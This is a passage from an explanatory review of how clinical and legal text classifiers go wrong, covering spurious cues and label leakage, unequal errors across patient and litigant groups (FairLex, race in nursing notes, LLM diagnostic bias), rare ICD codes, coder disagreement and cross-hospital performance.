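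Part of the remainder may come from the deletion itself. Removing only the word "alcohol" from "occasionally uses alcohol" would leave "occasionally uses", which sounds even more like drug use. Smoking may also explain some of it, since the researchers deleted alcohol and smoking separately, never together, and the error rate was 73.26% in notes that documented both. Drinkers' notes may also differ in ways that no list of words would capture, such as describing homelessness or being vague about drugs. An annotator would have to mark a vague note as "none/unknown", while a model might guess. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

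Sakib and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the errors. They gave the model three worked examples, then up to eight. They tried warning it never to infer one behaviour from another, and tried telling it to reason step by step before answering. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on labelled notes. The table gives the false positive rates, with the gap between the two groups in the last column.

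| Model and method | Drinking documented (%) | Not documented (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, instructions only | 66.21 | 28.83 | 37.4 |
| Llama-70B, three examples | 48.28 | 11.71 | 36.6 |
| Llama-70B, up to eight examples | 45.52 | 10.81 | 34.7 |
| Llama-70B, warning | 40.69 | 5.41 | 35.3 |
| Llama-70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.79 | 6.76 | 27.0 |
| Llama-8B, before fine-tuning | 73.10 | 37.39 | 35.7 |
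| Llama-8B, after fine-tuning | 32.41 | 12.16 | 20.3 |

Every method reduced the errors, but examples and warnings reduced them by about as much in both groups. They seem to have made the model less likely to report drug use in general, but not much less sensitive to whatever distinguishes drinkers' notes. The examples may simply have clarified the question, because alcohol is a drug in the everyday sense and a model without examples might count it as one. Only step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning substantially narrowed the gap between the groups, and neither closed it. Medical training did not prevent the errors either. Llama3-Med42-70B, a version adapted to medicine, still had a rate of 66.90% on drinkers' notes when given three examples.

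Sakib and colleagues do not report how many real drug users each method caused the models to miss. Without that number, it is hard to say which method a hospital should prefer, because a model that never flagged drug use would have a false positive rate of zero. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Among notes that documented drinking, Llama-70B without examples wrongly reported drug use for 71.15% of men (74 of 104) and 53.66% of women (22 of 41). Sakib and colleagues conclude that the model uses gender as a cue. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because the gap of 17 points has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Where the notes did not document drinking, the rates were almost identical, at 28.42% for men and 29.13% for women, so the model does not wrongly report drug use more often for men in general. Qwen-72B made errors more often for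 women who drank (68.29%) than for men who did (60.58%). A better test would be a counterfactual edit that changes only the patient's gender in each note. Without one, the gap could reflect other differences between men's and women's notes, such as how much the patients drank.

### Simulating another writer

An author's writing habits may involve sentence length, the order of topics and what they leave out, so deleting words does little to remove them. Feder and colleagues instead tried to show the classifier how each patient's note would have looked if someone else had written it. If the same diagnosis appears in many styles, style no longer helps the classifier predict it.

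Ideally, every caregiver would write a note about every patient. With *N* patients and *K* caregivers, the classifier would learn by minimising its average error over all *N* × *K* notes. Real hospitals have only one version of each note, so Feder and colleagues estimate the others using difference-in-differences, a technique from economics.

Suppose that Dr Lee wrote both the last progress note and the discharge summary for patient A. The researchers look for a patient B with similar medications and laboratory results, whose progress note is also by Dr Lee but whose discharge summary is by Dr Shah. In terms of the documents' vectors, the estimate of Dr Shah's summary for patient A is

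A's progress note + (B's discharge summary − B's progress note)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If B's progress note is (3, 4) and B's summary is (4, 7), the change is (1, 3). Adding that change to A's progress note, (2, 5), gives a simulated summary of (3, 8). This summary is labeled with A's diagnosis and added to the training data alongside the real summaries.

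This works only if A's notes would have changed in the same way as B's under the same doctor. The difference between B's two notes reflects both how the illness developed and how Dr Shah writes, so the match has to be close. Also, the simulated notes in the main experiments are vectors, so a doctor cannot read one to check whether it still describes the patient.

Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on notes from MIMIC-III and tested them on notes from elsewhere. One task was to identify medical conditions in notes from i2b2-2010, a collection made for a research competition. Adding the simulated notes to the training data raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs. The second task was to recognise the sections of a note without their headings, and performance on another institution's notes also improved substantially. Performance on MIMIC-III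 notes did not improve in either task, as one would expect if the method removes a cue that works only in those notes. An ordinary test on held-back notes from the same hospital would therefore have shown no benefit.

A simpler remedy is to reweight the training data. Suppose one doctor writes 10% of the notes and 20% of patients have pneumonia. If the two were unrelated, 2% of notes would be by that doctor about a pneumonia patient. If the actual share is 8%, each of those notes gets a weight of 2/8, or 0.25. Reweighting also helped on the unfamiliar notes, but less. It needs a lot of data when doctor and diagnosis are closely linked, because training then relies heavily on the few notes that break the pattern.

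The hospital results do not prove that writing style was the problem, since another hospital's notes differ in many ways besides who wrote them. Feder and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test on restaurant reviews. They selected reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the rating, then tested on data where that correlation had changed. Accuracy was 0.64 with ordinary training, 0.68 with reweighting, and 0.75 when a language model rewrote each review in the style of carefully matched ones. Adding reviews generated by the language model without any matching gave 0.62, slightly worse than ordinary training.

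### Notes that give away the outcome

More recent studies have usually used an attribution method to find suspicious words and then removed them. These studies show how difficult it is to remove a cue by deleting words, but they do not repeat the caregiver experiment, so they cannot confirm its gains.

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which patients would go home the day after spine surgery. They had records of 1,956 operations at one hospital, and 438 of the patients went home the next day. For those patients, they kept only notes from the day of surgery, so that no note could report the discharge itself. But these notes could still contain doctors' plans for discharge, such as "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled." SHAP, an attribution method, gave high scores to "discharge",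 its abbreviation "dc" and words about timing.

Cho and colleagues masked words that scored highly and appeared on a list of discharge-related terms, then retrained the classifier. In their example, only "tomorrow" is masked, and a reader could still guess the plan from "Likely home" and "if pain controlled". They acknowledge that a model may infer a missing word from its context. Masking did not consistently improve AUROC, and the classifier found fewer of the next-day discharges. They report that its probabilities became more cautious and better calibrated.

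The figures in their companion paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), do not support the claim about calibration. For one type of model, the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better) fell from 0.09 to 0.02 after masking. But a low Brier score is easier to get when the outcome is rarer, and only about 4% of the patients behind the second score went home the next day, compared with roughly a fifth of those behind the first. Three of the four models trained on masked notes identified no next-day discharges.

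The date filter may also have introduced a cue. For patients who stayed longer, it removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. A patient who left on the fifth day after surgery could still have notes from the first three days, and any mention of a second day in hospital would identify a longer stay. (Cho and colleagues elsewhere describe all the notes as coming from the day of surgery, which would avoid the problem.) *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common leak of this type, in which the records of patients with and without the outcome cover different parts of the stay.

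Whether to remove a phrase that gives away the diagnosis sometimes depends on when the classifier will be used. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* describes a classifier for children's respiratory diseases in India. The researchers first masked diagnostic words, including "wheeze" and "bronchitis". SHAP then showed that the classifier depended heavily on the field for the doctor's chest examination, which still contained phrases such as "wheeze present", so they dropped the whole field. That makes sense if the aim is to predict the disease before anyone examines the child. But a doctor diagnosing the child would listen to the chest, so a tool meant for use after the examination would lose some of its best evidence.

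A stricter approach than removing a list of forbidden words is to keep only the sections of a note whose content is known at admission. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) does this with MIMIC-III discharge summaries, using sections identified with the help of clinicians. These sections still come from a document that a doctor completed at the end of the stay, so, as with the Strasbourg facts, the doctor may have chosen what to emphasise with the outcome in mind.

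Many researchers predict events during a hospital stay from ICD codes, even though staff finalise these codes only after discharge, too late for the prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted death in hospital using only the codes for the same stay and got an AUROC of 0.976. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. One of their models also relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, which would make the code a sign of survival. In their review, 37 of the 92 MIMIC studies that predicted an event during the same stay used ICD codes, although MIMIC's documentation warns against this.

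### When a cue is useful but unsafe

A plan to discharge a patient tomorrow is good evidence that the patient will leave then, so a manager who needs to know how many beds will be free could reasonably use it. But the surgeon who wrote the plan learns nothing from a model that repeats it, and might mistake the model's prediction for a second opinion.

Test orders raise the same problem less obviously. Doctors order a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle, when they suspect a heart attack, so the order itself predicts a heart attack before the result arrives. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied laboratory tests for 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of the 174 tests whose timing and results they compared, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Doctors usually order a blood test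 in the middle of the night because they are worried about the patient. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, cite the finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at an unusual hour have lower three-year survival on average than patients with an abnormal count.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues examined how much of a model's performance could come from such traces. They trained networks on 42.9 million hospital stays, using basic patient and hospital details and the first day's charges. A charge shows that the hospital carried out a test or gave a drug, but not the test result. The networks predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records, including notes and results. For readmission within 30 days, the AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.77. The comparison is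 rough because the two models used different hospitals and patients, but it suggests that a model can score well largely by picking up what doctors already think.

Such a model can fail just when a doctor needs it. Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and gets a normal result. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model may keep the risk score high because the test was ordered. If the doctor then orders more tests to explain the score, those orders could raise it further. They also change the pattern of care the model learned from, so its past accuracy becomes a worse guide to its future accuracy.

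A change in hospital policy can have the same effect on a much larger scale. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017) describes a model that predicted whether a hospital would admit a patient. The largest group of patients with a shared explanation, 2,619 people, had the diagnosis "Unspecified", and the hospital had admitted about 80% of them. The hospital had once let doctors leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient. After that policy changed, a missing diagnosis no longer meant the same thing, but a model trained on the old records would still treat it as a sign of admission.

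## Unequal errors across patients and litigants

A classifier's overall score may not reveal that it makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Suppose a diagnosis code applies in 500 notes about patients in group A and 100 notes about patients in group B, and a model finds it in 400 of the first and 60 of the second. Recall is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, a gap of 20 points. Overall recall is 77% (460 out of 600), close to group A's recall because most of the notes come from that group. The *worst-group performance*, the lowest score of any group, is 60%. Both the gap and the worst-group performance are uncertain when a group is small. With 100 notes from group B, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

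### Why equal recall and equal precision conflict

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses two measures that are broader than the difference in recall between groups. The *demographic parity difference* is the difference in how often the model flags each group, whether or not the flags are correct. The *equalized odds difference* is the larger of the gap in recall and the gap in false positive rate.

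These measures can conflict when a label is more common in one group. Suppose that each group has 1,000 notes and that developers have improved the model until its recall is 80% in both. In both groups, it also wrongly flags 10% of the notes to which the code does not apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes where the code applies | 500 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 50 | 90 |
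| Precision | 89% | 47% |

The error rates are identical, but a flag in group B is wrong more often than not. For a group with recall *R*, precision *P* and base rate *p* (the share of notes where the code applies), the false positive rate must be

R × (1 − P) / P × p / (1 − p)

To match group A's recall and precision in group B, the model could wrongly flag only 1.1% of group B's notes without the code, compared with 10% in group A. Both measures can therefore be equal only if the model is much better at ruling out the code in group B, which developers can't usually arrange. A stricter threshold for group B would remove some wrong flags but also lower recall there.

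The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, an American system that estimated whether defendants would reoffend from questionnaires and criminal records. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) cites journalists' finding that it mislabelled Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as White people. Its developer defended it by citing "predictive parity", roughly equal precision across groups, which can hold for the same scores even when the rates of mislabelling differ.

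### Where the gaps come from

One cause of unequal errors is a shortage of examples from some groups. Training minimises the average error over all documents, so a group that supplies 5% of them has little influence on the trained model. Adding more documents from that group should help.

More documents will not help if the labels record past unequal treatment. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of algorithms that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Health systems that used these algorithms were far less likely to refer Black patients for that care than similar White patients. In law, *The Judge Variable* (2025) discusses a model of asylum decisions that relied more on the judge's identity and the hearing date than on the applicant's credibility or grounds for fearing persecution. Such a model can be accurate because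 it has learned which judges are strict.

Biased labels also make measures of unequal error unreliable. Suppose that 100 patients in each group have an illness, and doctors record it for 90 in group A and 60 in group B. A model that finds 80% of the recorded cases in each group appears to have no recall gap. But if it finds none of the unrecorded cases, it has caught 72 of the 100 sick patients in group A and only 48 of the 100 in group B.

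A pretrained model can also pick up associations from its training text before it sees any legal or clinical labels. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models for such associations with 24 sets of words, using 50 variations of the prompt for each. The models assigned words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups of patients. The bias score runs from −1 to 1. A model that gave 80% of the favourable words to White patients and 80% of the unfavourable ones to Black patients would score 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The average score was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status.

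The models had no neutral option, so these scores probably exaggerate how often the associations would matter in ordinary use. But Jia and colleagues found that stronger associations predicted stereotyped choices in a second task, where the model generated two fictional patients and chose which was more likely to follow medical advice. This task did not test whether a model would misread a real patient's notes.

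### Gaps between groups in court data

FairLex is the main benchmark for group gaps in legal classification. It covers four courts or court systems:

- the 11,000 Strasbourg cases, where the model predicts which articles the state violated
- 9,262 US Supreme Court cases, which it sorts into 14 subject areas
- more than 85,000 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions in German, French or Italian, where it predicts approval or dismissal
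- about 100,000 Chinese criminal cases, where it predicts the length of the prison term in six bands

Chalkidis and colleagues compared groups defined by ten attributes, including the applicant's gender and age, the respondent state, the language of the decision and the region. They used a small hierarchical BERT for each dataset.

Performance differed widely between some groups of cases. For Strasbourg cases, macro-F1 was 70.2 in those against Central and Eastern European states and 48.7 in those against other states. It was 46.2 for applicants aged 35 or under and 59.7 for the next age group. For Swiss cases, the model scored 83.4 on criminal law and 56.9 on public law.

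A shortage of examples explains only part of this. The smallest group had the worst score on just four of the ten attributes. Public law had more training cases than any other area of Swiss law and still came last. Women were defendants in only 8% of the Chinese training cases, yet the scores were 60.1 for women and 60.3 for men. In Strasbourg, women's cases were the minority but had the higher score, 60.6 against 54.4. (The text of the paper puts this gap at 16.2 points, but the scores in its table give 6.2.)

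The gap between groups of states is also hard to interpret. In the smaller group, 57% of test cases belonged to the class on which the model did worst, compared with 7% in the larger group. F1 depends on precision, so it can differ between groups with different label frequencies even if the model makes each kind of error at the same rate in both.

Chalkidis and colleagues then tried training methods designed to protect the worst-off group. One is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO). At each step, it calculates each group's average error, multiplies the group's weight by *e* to the power of that error, and rescales the weights to add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.7 and 0.3, their new weights are about 0.6 and 0.4, so training puts more emphasis on the group with the higher error.

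The table gives the mean macro-F1 across groups, the worst group's score, and the spread, which is the standard deviation of the groups' scores.

| Attribute | Ordinary training (mean / worst / spread) | Group DRO (mean / worst / spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent state, Strasbourg | 53.2 / 44.9 / 8.3 | 55.0 / 49.8 / 5.2 |
| Language, Switzerland | 67.8 / 65.0 / 2.1 | 70.5 / 69.9 / 0.6 |
| Area of law, Switzerland | 69.4 / 56.9 / 9.6 | 57.5 / 52.6 / 5.6 |
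| Region, China | 59.3 / 56.4 / 3.5 | 58.9 / 55.7 / 3.7 |

Group DRO worked well for Swiss languages. For Strasbourg states, it narrowed the gap from 16.6 to 10.4 points, but drawing equal numbers of cases from each group narrowed it to 11.0, so its changing weights added little. (The 16.6 points implied by these figures do not match the 21.5 reported elsewhere in the paper.) For Swiss areas of law, the groups became more equal because the model got worse, including on the worst group. Adversarial training, which Santosh and colleagues used against misleading cues, was an extreme example. It halved the spread between liberal and conservative US Supreme Court decisions, from 1.6 to 0.8, but the mean score fell from 78.1 to 41.0, so reporting only the spread would make the method look successful.

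El Kacemi and colleagues tried to weaken stereotypes in LEGAL-BERT by changing how it represents words related to warmth and competence, two qualities on which people often stereotype groups. They trained it on the Strasbourg data with five random seeds. They describe the labels as alleged violations, but the dataset version and label counts match the violations that the Court found. They grouped cases by searching the texts for keywords. The gender keywords put 931 of the 1,000 test cases in one group, so the comparison is weak evidence about differences between men and women. The ethnicity keywords, such as "Roma" and "refugee", picked out 136 cases.

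The average demographic parity difference for ethnicity hardly moved, from 11.9 points to 11.7, but the explanations changed. The researchers kept the 5% of tokens with the highest attributions, masked the rest, and measured how far the model's probability shifted. The shift rose from 0.128 to 0.170, so the highlighted words accounted for less of the prediction than before. Pairing the words at random had much the same effect. Someone monitoring only the explanations would have seen a clear difference and might have assumed that the model's treatment of the groups had changed too. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023), which tested five fairness methods and three rationale extraction methods, also reports that fairness and explainability vary independently.

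### Newer tests of language models on legal cases

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) ran eight language models on the Strasbourg part of FairLex and on eleven other datasets, and converted the results to fairness scores from 0 to 1. On the Strasbourg cases, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.28 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.33, while three small Llama models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The small models may have been equally inaccurate for all groups, which is a reason to report each group's accuracy alongside any fairness score. The models ranked differently on clinical exam questions that varied the patient's gender and ethnicity, where Claude scored 0.81 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.18.

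Group scores cannot show whether a person's identity caused an error, because the groups' cases differ in other ways. Counterfactual edits can, and Hu and colleagues used them to vary many personal details in the Chinese sentencing experiment. For each model, they tested 96 values of personal and procedural details, of which about ten would look significant by chance at a threshold of 0.1. With the randomness of the models' answers set as low as possible, 14 of 15 models had more significant results than chance could explain. Personal characteristics shifted sentences more than other details did. Models generally gave women shorter sentences where gender had an effect, and tended to give people registered in rural areas longer sentences where household registration had an effect.

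Earlier research found both patterns among human judges, so the models may have learned them from court records. But some models also responded to the parties' sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention. Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that court records are not the only source of the bias.

### Race in notes that do not mention it

The obvious precaution is to delete words that identify a patient's race before training. Adam and colleagues tested whether this removes the information about race from clinical notes. They took nursing notes about 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III and 29,807 from Columbia University's hospital in New York, all of whom had described themselves as Black or White. They deleted words that stated race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", along with New York neighbourhoods and area codes that could indicate it. Then they trained classifiers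 to predict each patient's race from the remaining text.

The best classifier, which combined two simple word-counting models, predicted patients' race with an AUROC of 0.83 on the Boston notes and 0.78 on the New York ones. Some of its clues were medical. "Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) pointed to Black patients. Words for redness, paleness and bruising pointed to White patients, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suspect that staff sometimes miss them on darker skin. Other clues concerned the patient's family or manner. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In New York, "very demanding" appeared in the notes of 0.24% of Black patients and 0.07% of White patients.

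Adam and colleagues cite earlier evidence that encoders trained on clinical text perform differently for racial and gender groups. They also fine-tuned the encoder SciBERT to predict race from the Boston notes. When they added "Loving and caring, independent with cares" to a note about a Black patient's family, the model's prediction changed from Black to White. They saw this change in several notes but do not report how often it occurred.

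Deleting more words helped only somewhat. Removing the 25 strongest clues for each race still left an AUROC of 0.73, because many weak clues add up. A mention of a husband is 1.28 times (64/50) as likely for a White patient in that group of women. Five independent clues of that strength would turn even odds into odds of about 3.4 to 1. Real clues overlap, so they add less than this, but a patient's notes contain hundreds of words.

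Adam and colleagues then simulated how this could affect care. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from the Boston data and randomly gave half of them an imaginary condition that called for treatment. They invented treatment records in which White patients with the condition were treated more often than Black patients with it, for example 80% against 70%. A model trained on these records, using notes without race words, recommended treatment less often for Black patients. A 10-point gap in the records led to a 3-point gap in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points. The model reproduced only part of the bias, presumably because it could infer race only imperfectly.

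An attribution would be little help here. Suppose that such a model recommends pain relief and the highlight falls on "bruising". A doctor will assume that the model has taken account of an injury. In fact the word may raise the score partly because White patients' notes mention bruising more often, and White patients received more pain relief in the training data. The highlight can be perfectly faithful, since the word did raise the score, and still not show why. (A later section covers attempts to find internal features linked to race.)

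Adam and colleagues also argue that doctors could not spot the problem, because 42 physicians guessed race correctly for only 54% of the notes they read. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model would have done no better on the same ten notes. The researchers chose four that the model had classified correctly, four that it had classified wrongly and two that it was unsure about. Still, the doctors called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses, which suggests that they saw few clues to race.

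### Changing only the patient's identity

The most direct way to test for unequal errors across patients is to change the description of the person and keep the symptoms the same. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, using 19 short case descriptions and two chatbots. In one heart case, ChatGPT-4 recommended a clot-dissolving treatment for a White man but not for a Black or Hispanic man. But they compared only one answer per version, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently when asked again.

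McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) used a much larger design in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They wrote 1,152 descriptions of a patient with eating problems and had ten versions of language models from five families diagnose each one, for 11,520 diagnoses. Each description opened with the patient's gender, race, age, income, English ability and whether they lived in a city. The rest of the text was identical within each matched pair. Half of the descriptions clearly met the criteria for anorexia, while the other half were ambiguous, with signs such as reduced appetite and social withdrawal.

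In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it only 23.6% of the time on average, and the patient's identity made a large difference. McCalla and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare two groups' odds of a diagnosis (the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it).

| Comparison | Diagnosis | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
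|---|---|---|
| Black vs White | Major depression | 6.09 (5.13–7.24) |
| Latine vs White | Major depression | 9.57 (8.00–11.45) |
| Asian vs White | Anorexia | 2.88 (2.44–3.42) |
| Female vs male | Anorexia | 0.43 (0.37–0.49) |

The paper describes the first result as Black patients being "over 6 times more likely" to receive the diagnosis, but 6.09 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 20% of White patients received a diagnosis of depression, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 6.09 gives odds of 1.52, or a probability of 60%, which is three times as high and still a very large effect for a few words in the introduction.

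All the ambiguous descriptions present essentially one clinical picture in three writing styles, so the narrow intervals do not mean that other illnesses would give similar results. The descriptions also have no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the models treat the same symptoms differently, but not which patients they misdiagnose. It does establish what caused the difference, whereas the drug-use experiment described earlier could not establish what caused its gap between men and women.

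### When identity is relevant

Differences between groups are not always faults. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black patients, so a model that suggested it equally often for everyone would be worse. When symptoms are ambiguous, a careful doctor also considers how common each illness is among similar patients. Such reasoning would produce roughly the pattern in McCalla and colleagues' results, with agreement on clear cases and differences on ambiguous ones.

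The sizes and directions of these differences are harder to defend. Prevalence alone can justify an odds ratio of 9.57 between patients with identical symptoms only if the odds of depression really are 9.57 times as high for Latine patients with those symptoms as for White patients with them. The models also diagnosed anorexia less often in women than in men, although it is more common in women. Prevalence figures can be misleading too, because they come from records of who received a diagnosis. McCalla and colleagues note that clinicians have long underdiagnosed anorexia in men, ethnic minorities and poorer patients.

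The same issue affects legal data. Texts that mention Roma applicants or refugees may well be more likely to involve discrimination or detention, so a model could be right to flag certain articles more often in those cases. The demographic parity difference still counts that as a disparity. Equalized odds is fairer in this respect because it compares only cases with the same true label, but it depends on those labels being sound.

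A better-designed test establishes whether the changed detail should affect the answer before anyone runs the model. Kim and colleagues used cases in which the standard of care did not depend on the patient's gender, race or status. Hu and colleagues left out crimes where the changed detail mattered legally. Adam and colleagues assigned their imaginary condition at random, so the treatment gap could have no medical justification. For a condition where identity does matter, clinicians could write the correct answer for each version of the patient, and researchers could count errors against those answers instead of counting every change as bias. Chalkidis and colleagues explain that European law makes a similar allowance, since a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group can still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

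## Errors from rare labels, disputed labels and new settings

Classifiers also make many errors that involve no misleading cue. A network may have had too few examples of a diagnosis to learn it. It may give a sensible code but be marked wrong because the coder who labelled the test note chose a different one. Or it may work well at one hospital and badly at another, where staff describe the same operation in different words.

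### Rare codes

Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, count about 26,000 ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, of which roughly 18,000 appear fewer than ten times. The usual benchmark excludes these rare codes. On the remaining 8,000, the encoder-based system PLM-ICD has a micro-F1 of 58.5% and a macro-F1 of 21.1%. When another team tested it on all 26,000, micro-F1 was 57.0% and macro-F1 was 4.9%. The comparison is approximate because the two teams prepared the data differently, but micro-F1 barely changed even though the added codes make up about 70% of the list.

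According to a replication study that *Code Like Humans* cites, a code's F1 rises with the logarithm of its number of training examples until about 100, then levels off. Going from 5 examples to 10 therefore helps about as much as going from 50 to 100.

A language model can look up a code that was rare or absent in its training data. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, chosen so that rare codes were well represented. They gave language models nine tools for searching the official index, code lists and guidelines. They also tested CodeSeeker, a system from *Code Like Humans* that takes a language model through four fixed steps. The table gives micro-F1 by how often a code appears in PLM-ICD's training data.

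| System | Rare (0–100) | Uncommon (101–1,000) | Common (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no tools | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, nine tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.2, nine tools | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 |
| CodeSeeker with Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |

PLM-ICD was best on common codes but poor on rare ones. Opus without tools did no better on the rare codes, so the improvement with tools came from looking things up, not from Opus's own knowledge.

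CodeSeeker did far better than the other systems on rare codes, but it failed almost completely on a second set of 153 notes about injuries and their causes. A patient who breaks a wrist falling downstairs at home needs one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place. The coding guidelines call for the third code even if nothing in the note draws attention to it. CodeSeeker's F1 on these codes was between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on rarity, compared with 0.26 to 0.44 for PLM-ICD. Opus with the nine tools scored between 0.28 and 0.36. Most of the codes it missed (66% to 86%, depending on the type) never came up in its searches.

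Combining the two approaches did not reliably help. When Yock and colleagues gave the language models PLM-ICD's suggestions, GPT-5.2 improved on rare codes but Opus got worse, apparently because it mostly checked the suggestions and searched less.

### When coders disagree

All these scores are calculated as if the test set's labels were correct. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2023) examined how far two people agree on a code. Two rheumatologists coded diagnoses from outpatient letters at a hospital in Salford, England, using SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with over 100,000 codes for clinical findings. This was easier than coding a discharge summary, since the letters listed the diagnoses and the doctors only had to find the matching codes.

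The doctors gave exactly the same code to 73% of 130 diagnoses. A panel of clinicians then agreed on a reference code for each one. On average, the doctors matched the reference 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a commercial program.

Many of the mismatches were minor. SNOMED CT is a hierarchy in which "inflammatory arthritis", for example, sits above "psoriatic arthritis". If a code one step away counts as a match, the doctors' score rises to 86% and the program's to 76%. The panel considered 98% of the doctors' codes and 88% of the program's good or acceptable. F1 gives no credit for a near miss and penalises it twice, because the chosen code counts as a false alarm and the reference code as a miss.

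Disagreement over labels limits how high a correct program can score. Suppose a hospital tests a program that always gives the reference code, using labels from one doctor who matches the reference 78% of the time. The program's measured accuracy will be 78%, and all its apparent errors will be the doctor's. If another program is right 61% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, both will be right in about 48% of cases (0.61 × 0.78). Its measured accuracy will be that 48% plus the share of cases in which both chose the same wrong code.

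A program can beat 78% on such a test only by reproducing some of the doctor's mistakes. A program trained on thousands of that doctor's labels might learn the doctor's habits and score 95%. A benchmark with labels like these cannot show which of two very good programs codes diagnoses more accurately. The 78% is uncertain by about 7 points either way because it comes from only 130 diagnoses.

Coders also leave codes out. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) estimates that MIMIC-III is missing up to 35% of the correct assignments for some common codes, particularly for conditions that were not the main reason for the admission. If 100 patients have such a condition and coders recorded it for 65, a program that finds all 100 has a measured precision of 65%. The estimate may be too high because it relies on software that detects conditions in the text, and coders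 are right to omit a condition that played no part in the stay.

### Other hospitals

Pandian, Vandervest and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing machine learning models from clinical free text*, trained a separate network for each of 44 American institutions. The networks used a short description of an operation to choose one of 48 billing codes for the anaesthesia. Their average accuracy was 92.5% on data from their own institution and 71.9% on data from the others. (Pandian and colleagues also give the average drop as 22.4 points, which does not quite match.)

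Classifiers do worse at other institutions partly because vocabulary differs. One institution writes "Left total knee replacement" where another writes "total knee arthroplasty" or "TKA". But when physicians corrected misspellings and spelled out abbreviations, accuracy at other institutions rose by no more than about half a percentage point. Training on 43 institutions and testing on the one left out worked much better, with an average accuracy of 84.6%. That is still about 8 points below the accuracy of a network trained on the institution's own records, so a hospital with enough labelled records may do best to train its own.

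Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, compared several kinds of model at two hospitals in Taiwan, one in Kaohsiung and one in Taitung. They trained the models on 2019 to 2021 records from Kaohsiung and tested them without retraining on later Kaohsiung records and on records from Taitung. The table gives F1 over the full list of codes.

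| Model | Kaohsiung, 2019–2021 | Kaohsiung, late 2024 | Taitung, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral (fine-tuned language model) | 0.780 | 0.754 | 0.620 |
| PLM-ICD (encoder) | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.573 |
| BiGRU (older recurrent network) | 0.571 | 0.501 | 0.184 |

(The paper prints 0.678 for PLM-ICD in late 2024, but the precision and recall beside it give 0.704.)

Performance fell far more with the move to Taitung than it did over three or four years in Kaohsiung. Taitung's patients had a different mix of illnesses, and its records less often included operation notes or pathology reports. However, the late-2024 scores may be somewhat inflated, because Kaohsiung's coders had suggestions from BioMistral or another model on screen for many of those records.

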